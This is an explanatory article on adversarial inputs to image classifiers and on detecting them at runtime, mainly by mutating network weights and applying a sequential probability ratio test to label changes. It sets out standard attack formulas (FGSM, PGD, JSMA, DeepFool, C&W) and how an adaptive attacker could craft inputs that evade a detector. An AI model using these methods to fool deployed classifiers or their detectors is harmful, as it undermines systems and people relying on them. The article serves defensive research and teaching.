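# Detecting Adversarial Inputs at Runtime: Model Mutation and Other Defences for Deep Networks

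## Adversarial inputs and what a runtime detector has to do

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the textbook example, an image classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog" after changes too faint for a person to notice. The weakness is older than deep learning. In the early 2000s, spammers got past statistical filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Around 2013, Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their respective colleagues showed that neural networks have the same weakness, and researchers have since built adversarial inputs for image classifiers, speech recognisers and malware detectors.

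A runtime detector examines inputs as they reach a deployed model and flags any that look adversarial, without changing or retraining the model. Detection by model mutation makes random changes to copies of the network and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Other detectors alter the input, read the network's internal activations, or compare a user's successive queries.

### Classifiers and small changes

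A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and computes one number for each class it knows. These numbers are the logits, $Z(x)_1, \dots, Z(x)_k$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one, and the label is the class with the largest logit:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_i Z(x)_i$$

The decision boundary is the surface in input space on which the two largest logits are equal. Even a small change to an input changes its label if it crosses this boundary. The gap between the two largest logits gives only a rough idea of how far an input is from the boundary, because logits can change steeply over a short distance.

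In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) start from a natural input $x$, one created without hostile intent, which the classifier $f$ labels $l$. An input $x'$ is an untargeted adversarial input if it is close to $x$ and $f(x') \neq l$. The adversarial input is targeted if the attacker chooses a particular wrong class $t$ in advance and achieves $f(x') = t$.

Researchers mostly use one of three distances to define "close". The $L_0$ distance counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. In MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, whose values we can take to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 under all three measures. Brightening every pixel by 0.03 gives an $L_0$ distance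 of 784, an $L_2$ distance of 0.84 and an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.03. The choice of distance therefore matters, because an $L_\infty$ budget lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, while an $L_0$ budget allows large changes to a few pixels. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 under $L_\infty$, so each colour value may change by up to about 3% of its range.

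Nobody can write a formula for whether a person would still give $x'$ the label of $x$, so all of these distances are imperfect substitutes for that condition. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small study in which people classified CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, had altered within the 8/255 budget. They estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly a tenth of such images.

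Some authors define the term more widely. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, count as adversarial every input that the network mislabels, including ordinary test images that no attacker has altered. Under that definition, a detector also has to catch the network's ordinary errors, which is useful in practice but is a different task from detecting attacks.

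### The standard attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the training loss $J_\theta(x, y)$. This loss is large when the network, with weights $\theta$, gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute, for every pixel at once, whether a small increase in that pixel would raise or lower the loss. Changing each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss pushes the network towards a mistake.

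The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J_\theta(x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which introduced the method, argues that it works because networks behave too much like linear functions. If each pixel in a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so thousands of imperceptible changes add up to a large one. One network tested in the paper misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

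Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. It starts from a random perturbation $\delta^0$ inside the permitted set $S$ and, after each step of size $\alpha$, pulls the perturbation back into $S$ if it has strayed outside:

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_S\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} J_\theta(x + \delta^{t-1}, y)\big)\Big)$$

PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it follows curvature in the loss that FGSM's single step doesn't account for. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 within the 8/255 budget to make training data, and forty steps to test a trained network.

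The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a small number of pixels by a large amount. It computes how each pixel affects the score of the attacker's target class and the scores of all the other classes, picks the pair of pixels that best raises the target while lowering the rest, and sets them to their maximum value. It repeats this until the network outputs the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels. Searching through pairs of pixels makes it slow and memory-intensive.

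DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that moves an input across the decision boundary. At each iteration it approximates the network as linear around the current point, computes the smallest step to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and takes the step. It stops once the actual network's predicted label changes.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, usually written C&W, comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) and treats the whole business as one optimisation problem. For a target class $t$ the $L_2$ version minimises

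$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target's logit rises relative to the largest of the others, and stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$. A binary search finds the constant $c$ that balances the two terms. With $\kappa = 0$, the second term stops falling as soon as the target's logit matches the largest of the others, so the resulting input is barely over the boundary. Setting $\kappa = 10$ makes the attack continue until the target leads by 10, which produces a high-confidence adversarial input, meaning one that the network assigns to the wrong class by a wide margin.

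This margin matters because several detectors look for inputs near a decision boundary. DeepFool and C&W with $\kappa = 0$ produce such inputs. FGSM and PGD perturb the input within a fixed limit but don't minimise the perturbation, so the result may lie well inside the wrong region. A detector's measured performance can therefore depend heavily on which attack its designers chose for the test, and even on the value of $\kappa$. When Wang and colleagues describe the C&W attack for their mutation experiments, they write the loss with $\kappa$ at zero.

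An attacker who cannot see inside the target network can still use these methods by querying it, training a substitute network to imitate its answers, and attacking the substitute. Inputs that fool the substitute often fool the target too, even when the two networks have different architectures and training data. Researchers call this transferability.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input, with higher scores being more suspicious, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The response to an alarm depends on the application. A face-recognition gate can reject the image and ask for another, and a content filter can pass the doubtful item to a person. A self-driving car has to keep responding to the road, so its designers need a fallback, such as a different sensor or a cautious default action. The operator can set $\tau$ lower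 when alarms are easier to handle.

At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that raise an alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that do. Suppose a detector gives five normal inputs the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40, and four adversarial inputs the scores 0.12, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.80.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
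|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.30 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.11 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial inputs but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, summarises the detector's performance in one number that does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so it is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of an adversarial and a normal input. The adversarial input with score 0.12 is below the normal inputs with 0.15 and 0.40, and the one with score 0.35 is below the normal input with 0.40. The adversarial input scores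 higher in the other 17 pairs, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can still raise too many false alarms to deploy. If a service receives 100,000 inputs a day, 100 of them adversarial, our detector at the threshold of 0.30 catches 75 of the 100 but also raises about 20,000 false alarms, so fewer than four alarms in a thousand are real. Most inputs to most systems are innocent, so the detection rate at a low false alarm rate is usually more useful to an operator than the AUROC. Carlini and Wagner tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10, a dataset for which the detectors' designers had made no claims, and found that a 70% detection rate required a 40% false alarm rate. They counted that alone as a failure, before anyone had tried to evade the detectors.

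### What the attacker knows

Detection is a different problem when the attacker is also trying to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge, and much of the later literature uses these levels or similar ones.

A zero-knowledge attacker has full access to the classifier but doesn't know that a detector exists, so they run an ordinary attack. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. They can train their own copy on similar data, attack the copy, and rely on the resulting adversarial inputs also working against the original. A perfect-knowledge attacker has full access to both the classifier and the detector, including the detector's parameters, and can optimise directly against both.

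The levels also suggest an order of testing. The tester starts with a strong attack by someone unaware of the detector. If the detector misses it, there is little point in testing further. If the detector catches it, the tester moves to an attacker with perfect knowledge. The limited-knowledge test is informative only if the detector withstands the unaware attacker but not the fully informed one, because it then shows whether keeping the parameters secret gives any protection.

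An adaptive attack is an attack that someone designs with knowledge of the defence. Against a detector it must meet two conditions at once, with $x'$ still close to $x$:

$$f(x') \neq l \qquad \text{and} \qquad s(x') \leq \tau$$

Each condition is easy to meet by itself. Any of the standard attacks will fool an undefended classifier, and the unmodified image will usually raise no alarm. The detector is useful only if the two conditions are hard to meet together within the distance budget. An attacker trying to meet both would naturally add a penalty for suspicion to the C&W objective, for instance $d \cdot \max(s(x') - \tau, 0)$ with a second constant $d$, and run gradient descent on the total.

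In practice this may fail for reasons unrelated to the detector's security. The score may have no usable gradient, or its size may vary so much that no constant balances the terms. Carlini and Wagner stress that the choice of loss function is critical, and that the obvious choice often makes a detector look much more robust than it is. A successful adaptive attack therefore shows that the detector can be evaded within the given distance budget, but a failed one is weak evidence of robustness because the attacker may not have tried hard enough.

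### Why researchers turned to detection

The first defences tried to make the network label adversarial inputs correctly. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one, seemed to be a general-purpose remedy until the C&W attack defeated it in 2016. A year later, Carlini and Wagner wrote that no defence had yet managed to classify adversarial inputs correctly, and that researchers had turned to detection because of this difficulty. A detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an input, not find the right label, and it can be added to a network that already works. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors, which seven papers had proposed in about a year, and evaded all of them.

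The main alternative is adversarial training, which builds the attack into the training itself. Where ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss small on the training images, adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted alteration of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq 8/255} J_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

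In practice, PGD approximately solves the inner maximisation again for every batch of images. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that, with the usual ten steps, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as a normal one.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the standard leaderboard. Its newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, and the network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first. That network labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% of images under attack within 8/255, while an ordinarily trained network scores 94.78% and 0.00%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks a different network as the most robust, at 75.28% under attack, but RobustBench lists that network at 73.10%. Either result is real progress, but the attack still turns a right answer from the network by Bartoldson and colleagues into a wrong one on one image in five, and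 that network needed 300 million synthetic training images to reach its accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with further scaling.

Few adversarially trained networks keep their ordinary accuracy as well as this one does. Bunzel compared the networks in that CIFAR-10 table with conventionally trained networks of the same or a related architecture, and found that they were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. An operator who cannot afford the training or accept the lost accuracy still has reason to want a detector. RobustBench is little help in choosing one because it accepts only defences that compute their output without randomness, which excludes any detector that randomly changes the network.

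## How model mutation exposes an adversarial input

Detection by model mutation comes from software testing, where programmers plant small faults in a program to check whether their tests detect them.

### Mutation testing, from programs to networks

Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing as a student in 1971. A tester makes many copies of a working program and puts one small fault into each to create "mutants". The tester then runs the same tests on the original and on every mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if the original passes it and the mutant fails. A mutant that passes every test survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. If it is low, the tests would probably miss real faults too.

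Suppose a program gives a discount when `age >= 65`, and a mutant has `age > 65` instead. Tests with customers aged 30 and 80 give the same result on both versions, so the mutant survives. A test with a customer aged exactly 65 kills it, because the two versions differ only at the boundary between discount and no discount.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to neural networks in *DeepMutation*. A network's behaviour depends mostly on its trained weights rather than on hand-written code, so *DeepMutation* introduces faults into both. Eight source-level operators damage the training data or program, for example by mislabelling some images or deleting a layer. The tester must then train each mutant from scratch, which can take hours. Eight model-level operators change the trained network directly and need no further training.

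Ma and colleagues also had to change the mutation score. Among thousands of test images, at least one nearly always changes its label, which is enough to kill almost every mutant of a network. For each mutant, they therefore count the classes with at least one test image that the original network labels correctly and the mutant does not. They divide this count by the total number of classes and average the result over the mutants. Test sets drawn evenly from all ten classes scored higher in every comparison than test sets drawn mostly from one class, as they should on a measure of test quality.

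For detection, the useful part of *DeepMutation* is Ma and colleagues' argument that the closer an input is to the original network's decision boundary, the more mutants it is likely to kill, much like the customer aged 65. They support this with a diagram of two classes and two mutants, not with measured distances.

The analogy with software is open to dispute. Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, point out that classical mutants imitate mistakes a competent programmer might make. The "programmer" of a trained network is an optimisation routine, which would not suddenly change an activation function or duplicate a layer. Developers of later tools have tried to make mutants more realistic. DeepCrime, for example, derives its operators from faults people have made in deep-learning systems, according to *Mutation Testing for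 Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026). The objection matters less for a detector, which needs mutants whose outputs differ on suspicious inputs and agree on normal ones, whether or not anyone would make those faults by accident.

### Four ways to make a mutant

Wang and colleagues presented their detector at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2019. It uses many mutants of a network to judge a single input whose correct label is unknown, whereas mutation testing uses them to judge a set of test inputs with known labels. Four of the detector's five designers had already tried changing the input instead of the network in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018).

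They ruled out the source-level operators because training the hundreds of mutants they needed would have taken too long. Of the eight model-level operators, they kept the four that suited their networks. All four change the weights of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through an activation function. The common ReLU function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

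For example, a neuron with incoming values (2, 1, 1) and weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) has a weighted sum of 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.4, which is also its output. Each operator changes this output in a different way.

| Operator | Change to the example neuron | New output |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | A random draw, here 0.2, replaces the weight 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight shuffling | The weights change places: (−0.5, 0.3, 0.8) | 0.1 |
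| Neuron switch | The neuron receives another neuron's weights: (0.1, 0.6, −0.2) | 0.6 |
| Neuron activation inverse | Every weight changes sign: (−0.8, 0.5, −0.3) | 0 |

Gaussian fuzzing changes individual weights. *DeepMutation* draws each new value from a normal distribution centred on the old one, so the weight usually changes only a little. Wang and colleagues instead use a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of all the weights in that layer. The new value therefore doesn't depend on the old one, and an unusually large weight will almost certainly shrink. The mutant stays similar to the original model only because most of its weights are unchanged.

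Weight shuffling keeps a neuron's weights but reassigns them among its inputs. Neuron switch exchanges the weights of two neurons in the same layer. Each neuron then computes what the other used to compute, while the next layer still applies the same weights to their outputs as before.

Neuron activation inverse multiplies all of a neuron's weights by −1. If we ignore the constant that most neurons add to their sum, a ReLU neuron that was active for a given input becomes inactive, and vice versa. This changes the neuron drastically, but it is only one of many in the network.

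The mutation rate sets how many weights or neurons change. For MNIST, Wang and colleagues used LeNet, which has 236 neurons. That total fits LeNet's usual layout of 6 and 16 convolutional filters followed by layers of 120, 84 and 10 neurons, if each filter counts as one neuron. At a rate of 0.01, the activation inverse operator picks three neurons (2.36 rounded up). For CIFAR-10 they used GoogLeNet, which has 7,914 neurons counted the same way. At a rate of 0.005, the operator inverts 40 of them.

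The same mutation rate can cause quite different amounts of damage under different operators. Gaussian fuzzing applies the rate to weights, while the other three apply it to neurons. Neuron switch also selects neurons separately in each layer and needs at least two per layer to exchange. At a rate of 0.003, it selects only one in any layer with 333 neurons or fewer, which is probably why Wang and colleagues found this rate too low to make neuron-switch mutants for CIFAR-10.

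### Keeping only the accurate mutants

A random change sometimes ruins a network, causing it to relabel normal and adversarial inputs alike. Wang and colleagues therefore discard any mutant that keeps less than 90% of the original's accuracy on the test set. Their original networks were 98.3% accurate on MNIST and 90.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, so mutants needed about 88.5% and 81.5% respectively. *DeepMutation* similarly removes mutants that mislabel more than 20% of the images that the original labels correctly.

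The filter ensures that normal inputs have a low label change rate on average, at least if they resemble the test set. A mutant that gets 88.5% of the MNIST images right gets 11.5% wrong, so it can have changed the label on no more than about 12% of the images that the original model labelled correctly. The same calculation gives a limit of about 20% for CIFAR-10. The filter sets no such limit for adversarial inputs, so experiments are needed to show whether their labels change more often.

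### The label change rate

Let $F$ be the set of mutants that pass the filter, and $f$ the original network. The label change rate (LCR) of an input $x$ is the share of mutants that label it differently from the original:

$$\varsigma(x) = \frac{|\{f_i \in F : f_i(x) \neq f(x)\}|}{|F|}$$

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the original network labels it "dog". Of ten mutants, six also label it "dog", three label it "cat" and one labels it "deer". Four of the ten labels differ from the original network's, so the LCR is 0.4. For the unaltered photograph, the original network and nine mutants give the label "cat" and one mutant gives "dog", so the LCR is 0.1.

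The calculation does not use the correct label, so it can run on a deployed system. It also counts every label change equally, so "cat" and "deer" count the same in the example, although only "cat" is correct. A high LCR is therefore a reason to distrust the original label, but it does not show which label is correct.

To check that the LCR separates adversarial inputs from normal ones, Wang and colleagues made 500 accurate mutants for almost every combination of operator and mutation rate. They measured the LCR of 1,000 normal test images and up to 1,000 adversarial inputs from each attack. Their black-box attack ran FGSM on a substitute network. The table gives average LCRs for mutants made by activation inverse.

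| Inputs | MNIST, rate 0.01 | MNIST, rate 0.05 | CIFAR-10, rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.28% | 3.88% | 5.05% |
| C&W | 12.07% | 27.73% | 33.95% |
| DeepFool | 37.62% | 50.30% | 47.70% |
| Black-box | 44.94% | 53.97% | 21.66% |
| FGSM | 47.56% | 54.54% | 27.87% |
| JSMA | 50.80% | 59.07% | 47.75% |
| Mislabelled, no attack | 14.58% | 32.53% | 32.18% |

The averages for attacked inputs are at least nine times the normal average on MNIST at the lower rate, and at least four times on CIFAR-10. The ordering is the same for the other three operators, though neuron switch has almost no effect on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.005, where every group averages below 1%.

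Individual inputs vary widely around these averages. For FGSM on MNIST at the lower rate, the 99% confidence interval is 47.56% ± 3.56 points. If that interval was calculated over the 1,000 images in the usual way, the standard deviation is about 44 points, close to the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 100% with that mean. Many of the images must then have an LCR near 0 or near 100%. The detector would classify an FGSM image with an LCR near 0 as normal, even if the group average is high.

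### The near-boundary explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the decision boundary. An attacker wants the smallest change that alters the label, so the attack tends to stop just after the input crosses the boundary. Each mutation moves the boundary slightly at random. A normal input is usually too far away for this to change its label, but an adversarial input that has only just crossed may end up back on its original side.

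A simple model makes this concrete. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let an input be at a distance $m$ from the boundary, and let each mutation shift the boundary towards or away from it by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the shift follows a normal distribution, the label changes with probability

$$P(\text{shift} > m) = 1 - \Phi(m/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Put a normal input at $m = 2$ and an adversarial input at $m = 0.2$. With $\sigma = 1$, the normal input changes its label in 2.3% of mutants and the adversarial one in 42%, about 18 times as often.

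A higher mutation rate corresponds to a larger $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 2$, the normal input's LCR rises to 16%, but the adversarial input's rises only to 46%, so the ratio falls from 18 to 3. The adversarial input's LCR was already close to its 50% limit, whereas larger shifts in the decision boundary can now reach the normal input.

The measured ratios fall in the same way. On MNIST, the average LCR of FGSM inputs is 37 times that of normal inputs at a rate of 0.01 and 14 times at 0.05. Wang and colleagues give a similar reason, that the LCR of normal inputs starts much lower and so grows faster in proportion. A falling ratio does not necessarily make detection harder. The gap in LCR between C&W and normal inputs grows from 11 to 24 percentage points over the same change in rate.

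Some independent evidence supports the claim that normal inputs lie far enough from the decision boundary to keep their labels after mutation. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares the boundaries of different models and finds that the gap between them is smaller than the distance from the data points to either boundary. A mutant shares most of its weights with the original model, so its boundary should be even closer to the original's.

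Other evidence fits this explanation less well. On MNIST, C&W produces the lowest LCR of any attack, at 12%. Under this explanation it should produce the highest, because it minimises the change and so should leave inputs closest to the boundary. FGSM, which doesn't minimise the change and moves every pixel by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 48%. The ordering on CIFAR-10 fits the explanation better, with DeepFool near the top and FGSM near the bottom.

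The model above also can't produce an LCR over 50%, because a symmetric shift moves the boundary away from the input as often as towards it. Yet the average for JSMA on MNIST is 59% at the higher mutation rate. Either the mutants are biased towards other labels, or the input has several boundaries around it, so that a shift in almost any direction changes the label. *GGT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) suggests something like the second explanation, that an adversarial input may cross different boundaries in different altered networks and so receive several labels.

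Direct measurements of distance are a more serious problem for the explanation. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) reports a mean $L_2$ distance to the nearest boundary of 0.37 for adversarial inputs and 0.27 for natural ones, so the natural inputs were slightly closer. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) finds that an attack needs very few steps to push a real image across the boundary of a randomly chosen wrong class, and this measure does not distinguish ordinary adversarial images from real ones.

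These results are consistent with the LCR measurements if distance to the nearest boundary is the wrong thing to measure. An attacker looks for the worst direction, while a random mutation is not chosen to move the boundary in that direction. A natural image can be very close to the boundary in a few unusual directions and far from it in nearly all others. An adversarial image may be in a small pocket of the wrong class, where random changes easily produce another label. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* offers some support for this explanation, because the adversarial images that are close to the boundary also tend to lose their label when random noise is added. However, that evidence concerns changes to the input, and changes to the weights may not have the same effect.

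Whichever version is right, the method depends on mutation easily changing the labels of adversarial inputs. Chen and colleagues argue that the accuracy filter and the low mutation rate keep every mutant's decision boundary close to the original network's, so a high-confidence adversarial input, far inside the wrong class, can keep its label in nearly all of them. They propose replacing the mutants with heavily pruned and retrained networks, whose boundaries differ more.

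### Ordinary errors also raise the rate

Wang and colleagues count every mislabelled input as adversarial, so their experiments include 171 MNIST and 951 CIFAR-10 test images that the original networks misclassified without any attack. The last row of the table shows that the average LCRs of these images are similar to those of attacked ones. On MNIST at the lower rate, their average is higher than that of C&W, and on CIFAR-10 it is higher than those of FGSM and the black-box attack.

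A high label change rate (LCR) indicates that the network's answer is fragile, and it can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary misclassification. That may suit the operator of a medical classifier, since a wrong diagnosis does harm whatever its cause. But a security team that investigates each alarm as a possible attack would waste time on the network's own errors.

Under the wide definition, an alarm on a mislabelled but untouched image counts as a successful detection in these experiments, though a team looking for attacks would call it a false alarm. The "normal" row leaves such images out. The CIFAR-10 network mislabels 9.5% of its test images, and including them at their own average LCR would raise the average LCR for all untouched images from 5.05% to about 7.6%. The difference would be larger for a less accurate network.

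## The sequential test that turns label changes into a decision

Wang and colleagues used 500 mutants to measure each label change rate (LCR) in their experiments. A deployed detector has to judge inputs one at a time, and running 500 extra networks on each would be slow and wasteful. If the first fifteen mutants all give a different label from the original network, the other 485 are very unlikely to change the conclusion.

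Their detector therefore lets the number of mutants depend on the input. It runs mutants one at a time, updates the evidence after each, and stops once the evidence is strong enough to classify the input as adversarial or normal. The stopping rule is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. An inspector who finds several faulty items early can reject the batch without testing the rest. Wang and colleagues apply the SPRT to random variants of the network, after other researchers had applied it to random variants of an input.

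### The two hypotheses

The test compares the input's LCR, $\varsigma(x)$, with a threshold $\varsigma_h$:

$$H_0: \varsigma(x) > \varsigma_h \qquad\qquad H_1: \varsigma(x) \leq \varsigma_h$$

The detector raises an alarm if it accepts $H_0$ and clears the input as normal if it accepts $H_1$. Here $\varsigma(x)$ is the probability that a newly made accurate mutant would change the label. The share of label changes among the mutants tried so far is an estimate of this probability.

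If the true rate is almost exactly at the threshold, determining which side it is on can take an enormous number of mutants. The test therefore has an indifference region that extends $\delta$ on each side of the threshold. It compares the two edges of this region, $p_0 = \varsigma_h + \delta$ and $p_1 = \varsigma_h - \delta$, and gives no guarantee for inputs whose rate lies between them.

Two error levels apply outside the region. The level $\alpha$ limits the probability of clearing an input whose LCR is $p_0$ or higher, and $\beta$ limits the probability of raising an alarm for an input whose LCR is $p_1$ or lower. QuantEcon's online lecture on the SPRT, *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, defines a type I error as rejecting a true null hypothesis and a type II error as accepting a false one. Wang and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the LCR is $p_0$ or higher, so their type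 I error is a wrongly cleared input, whereas in many other tests it is a false alarm. Chen and colleagues, who use the same test with pruned networks, describe $\alpha$ as the probability of a false alarm and $\beta$ as that of a miss. The difference does not affect their results because both groups set both levels to 0.05, but it would matter to anyone who wanted unequal levels.

### The likelihood ratio and its bounds

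Suppose that $z$ of the first $n$ mutants change the label. If each mutant does so independently with probability $p$, the probability of that exact sequence of results is $p^z(1-p)^{n-z}$. The test divides this probability at the lower edge of the region by the same probability at the upper edge:

$$pr = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that the results fit the high rate better, which favours an alarm. A ratio well above 1 favours clearing the input. The detector stops when the ratio reaches one of two bounds:

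$$pr \leq \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{alarm} \qquad\qquad pr \geq \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{clear}$$

Between the bounds, it runs another mutant. Wald proved that the ratio eventually reaches one of the bounds with probability 1.

The test raises an alarm only when the results so far are at most $\beta/(1-\alpha)$ times as likely at $p_1$ as at $p_0$. Summing over all sequences of results that end in an alarm shows that the probability of an alarm at $p_1$ is at most $\beta/(1-\alpha)$ times the probability at $p_0$, which can't exceed 1. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.05, the probability of a wrong alarm at $p_1$ is therefore at most 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, which is close to the nominal 5%. The same argument in reverse gives the same limit for wrongly clearing an input at $p_0$.

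The logarithm of the ratio is easier to follow, because each mutant simply adds a fixed amount to it:

$$\log pr = z \log\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n-z)\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

The first logarithm is negative and the second positive. Each label change moves the total towards an alarm, and each unchanged label moves it towards clearance.

### Why the threshold comes from normal inputs

Setting the threshold halfway between the typical LCR of normal inputs and that of adversarial ones would require knowing both rates in advance. An operator can measure the rate for normal inputs, but the adversarial rate depends on the attack. With activation-inverse mutants on CIFAR-10, it ranged from about 22% to 48% across attacks, and a new attack could produce a rate outside that range.

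Wang and colleagues therefore start from the average LCR of their normal test images and take the upper limit of its 99% confidence interval, $\varsigma_{nr}$. The threshold is a multiple of this limit:

$$\varsigma_h = \rho \cdot \varsigma_{nr}, \qquad \rho \geq 1$$

They try $\rho$ at 1, 1.5 and 2 on MNIST, and at 1, 2 and 3 on CIFAR-10. They recommend a small $\rho$, which raises more alarms, where safety matters most. They set $\delta$ to a tenth of $\varsigma_{nr}$.

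The confidence interval describes the average over normal inputs, and individual inputs vary far more than that average does. For CIFAR-10 the interval is 5.05% ± 0.91 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between images if the interval was calculated in the usual way from all 1,000. Many normal images must then have an LCR close to zero, while a minority are far above the 5.96% threshold. Measuring more images wouldn't reduce this variation. With 4,000 images, the margin would halve and the threshold would fall to about 5.5%, so slightly more normal images would exceed it.

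An operator who wants a particular false alarm rate could instead set the threshold at a percentile of the individual LCRs of normal inputs. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, 5% of normal inputs would have an LCR above it.

### A worked example from CIFAR-10

The following is our own arithmetic, using the published settings for activation-inverse mutants at a mutation rate of 0.005. With $\rho = 1$, the threshold is 5.05 + 0.91 = 5.96%. The indifference region extends 0.596 points on either side, so $p_1$ is 5.364% and $p_0$ is 6.556%. Each label change adds

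$$\log\frac{0.05364}{0.06556} \approx -0.201$$

to the log ratio, and each unchanged label adds

$$\log\frac{1-0.05364}{1-0.06556} \approx +0.0127$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, the bounds are $\log(0.05/0.95) \approx -2.94$ and $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx +2.94$.

One label change therefore cancels out about sixteen unchanged labels. We should expect this with a threshold near 6%, because an input at the threshold changes its label for about one mutant in seventeen, and its log ratio should then not drift up or down.

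If every mutant changes the label, the detector raises an alarm after 15 mutants, since 15 × 0.201 is just over 2.94. An input with an LCR of 48%, about the average for DeepFool and JSMA, moves the log ratio by −0.48 × 0.201 + 0.52 × 0.0127 ≈ −0.090 per mutant on average, so it reaches the alarm bound after about 33 mutants. If no mutant changes the label, the detector needs 233 mutants to clear the input.

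The table gives approximate averages for these and other rates, assuming that the supply of mutants is unlimited.

| Input's true LCR | Usual outcome | Mutants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Alarm | 15 |
| 48% | Alarm | 33 |
| 22% | Alarm | 86 |
| 5.96% (the threshold) | Either | 3,400 |
| 5.05% (the normal average) | Clear | 1,500 |
| 0% | Clear | 233 |

A test that used a fixed number of mutants, with the same indifference region and error levels, would need about 4,300 mutants for every input. The SPRT needs fewer on average at every rate in the table, and the difference is largest when the label changes very often. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error probabilities uses fewer observations on average when the true rate is at either edge of the indifference region.

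Accepting an input as normal takes more mutants than flagging one as adversarial, because a single unchanged label is weak evidence. Even an input with an LCR of 6.556% keeps its label in more than 93% of mutants. Most inputs are normal, so the test will usually need the larger number of mutants.

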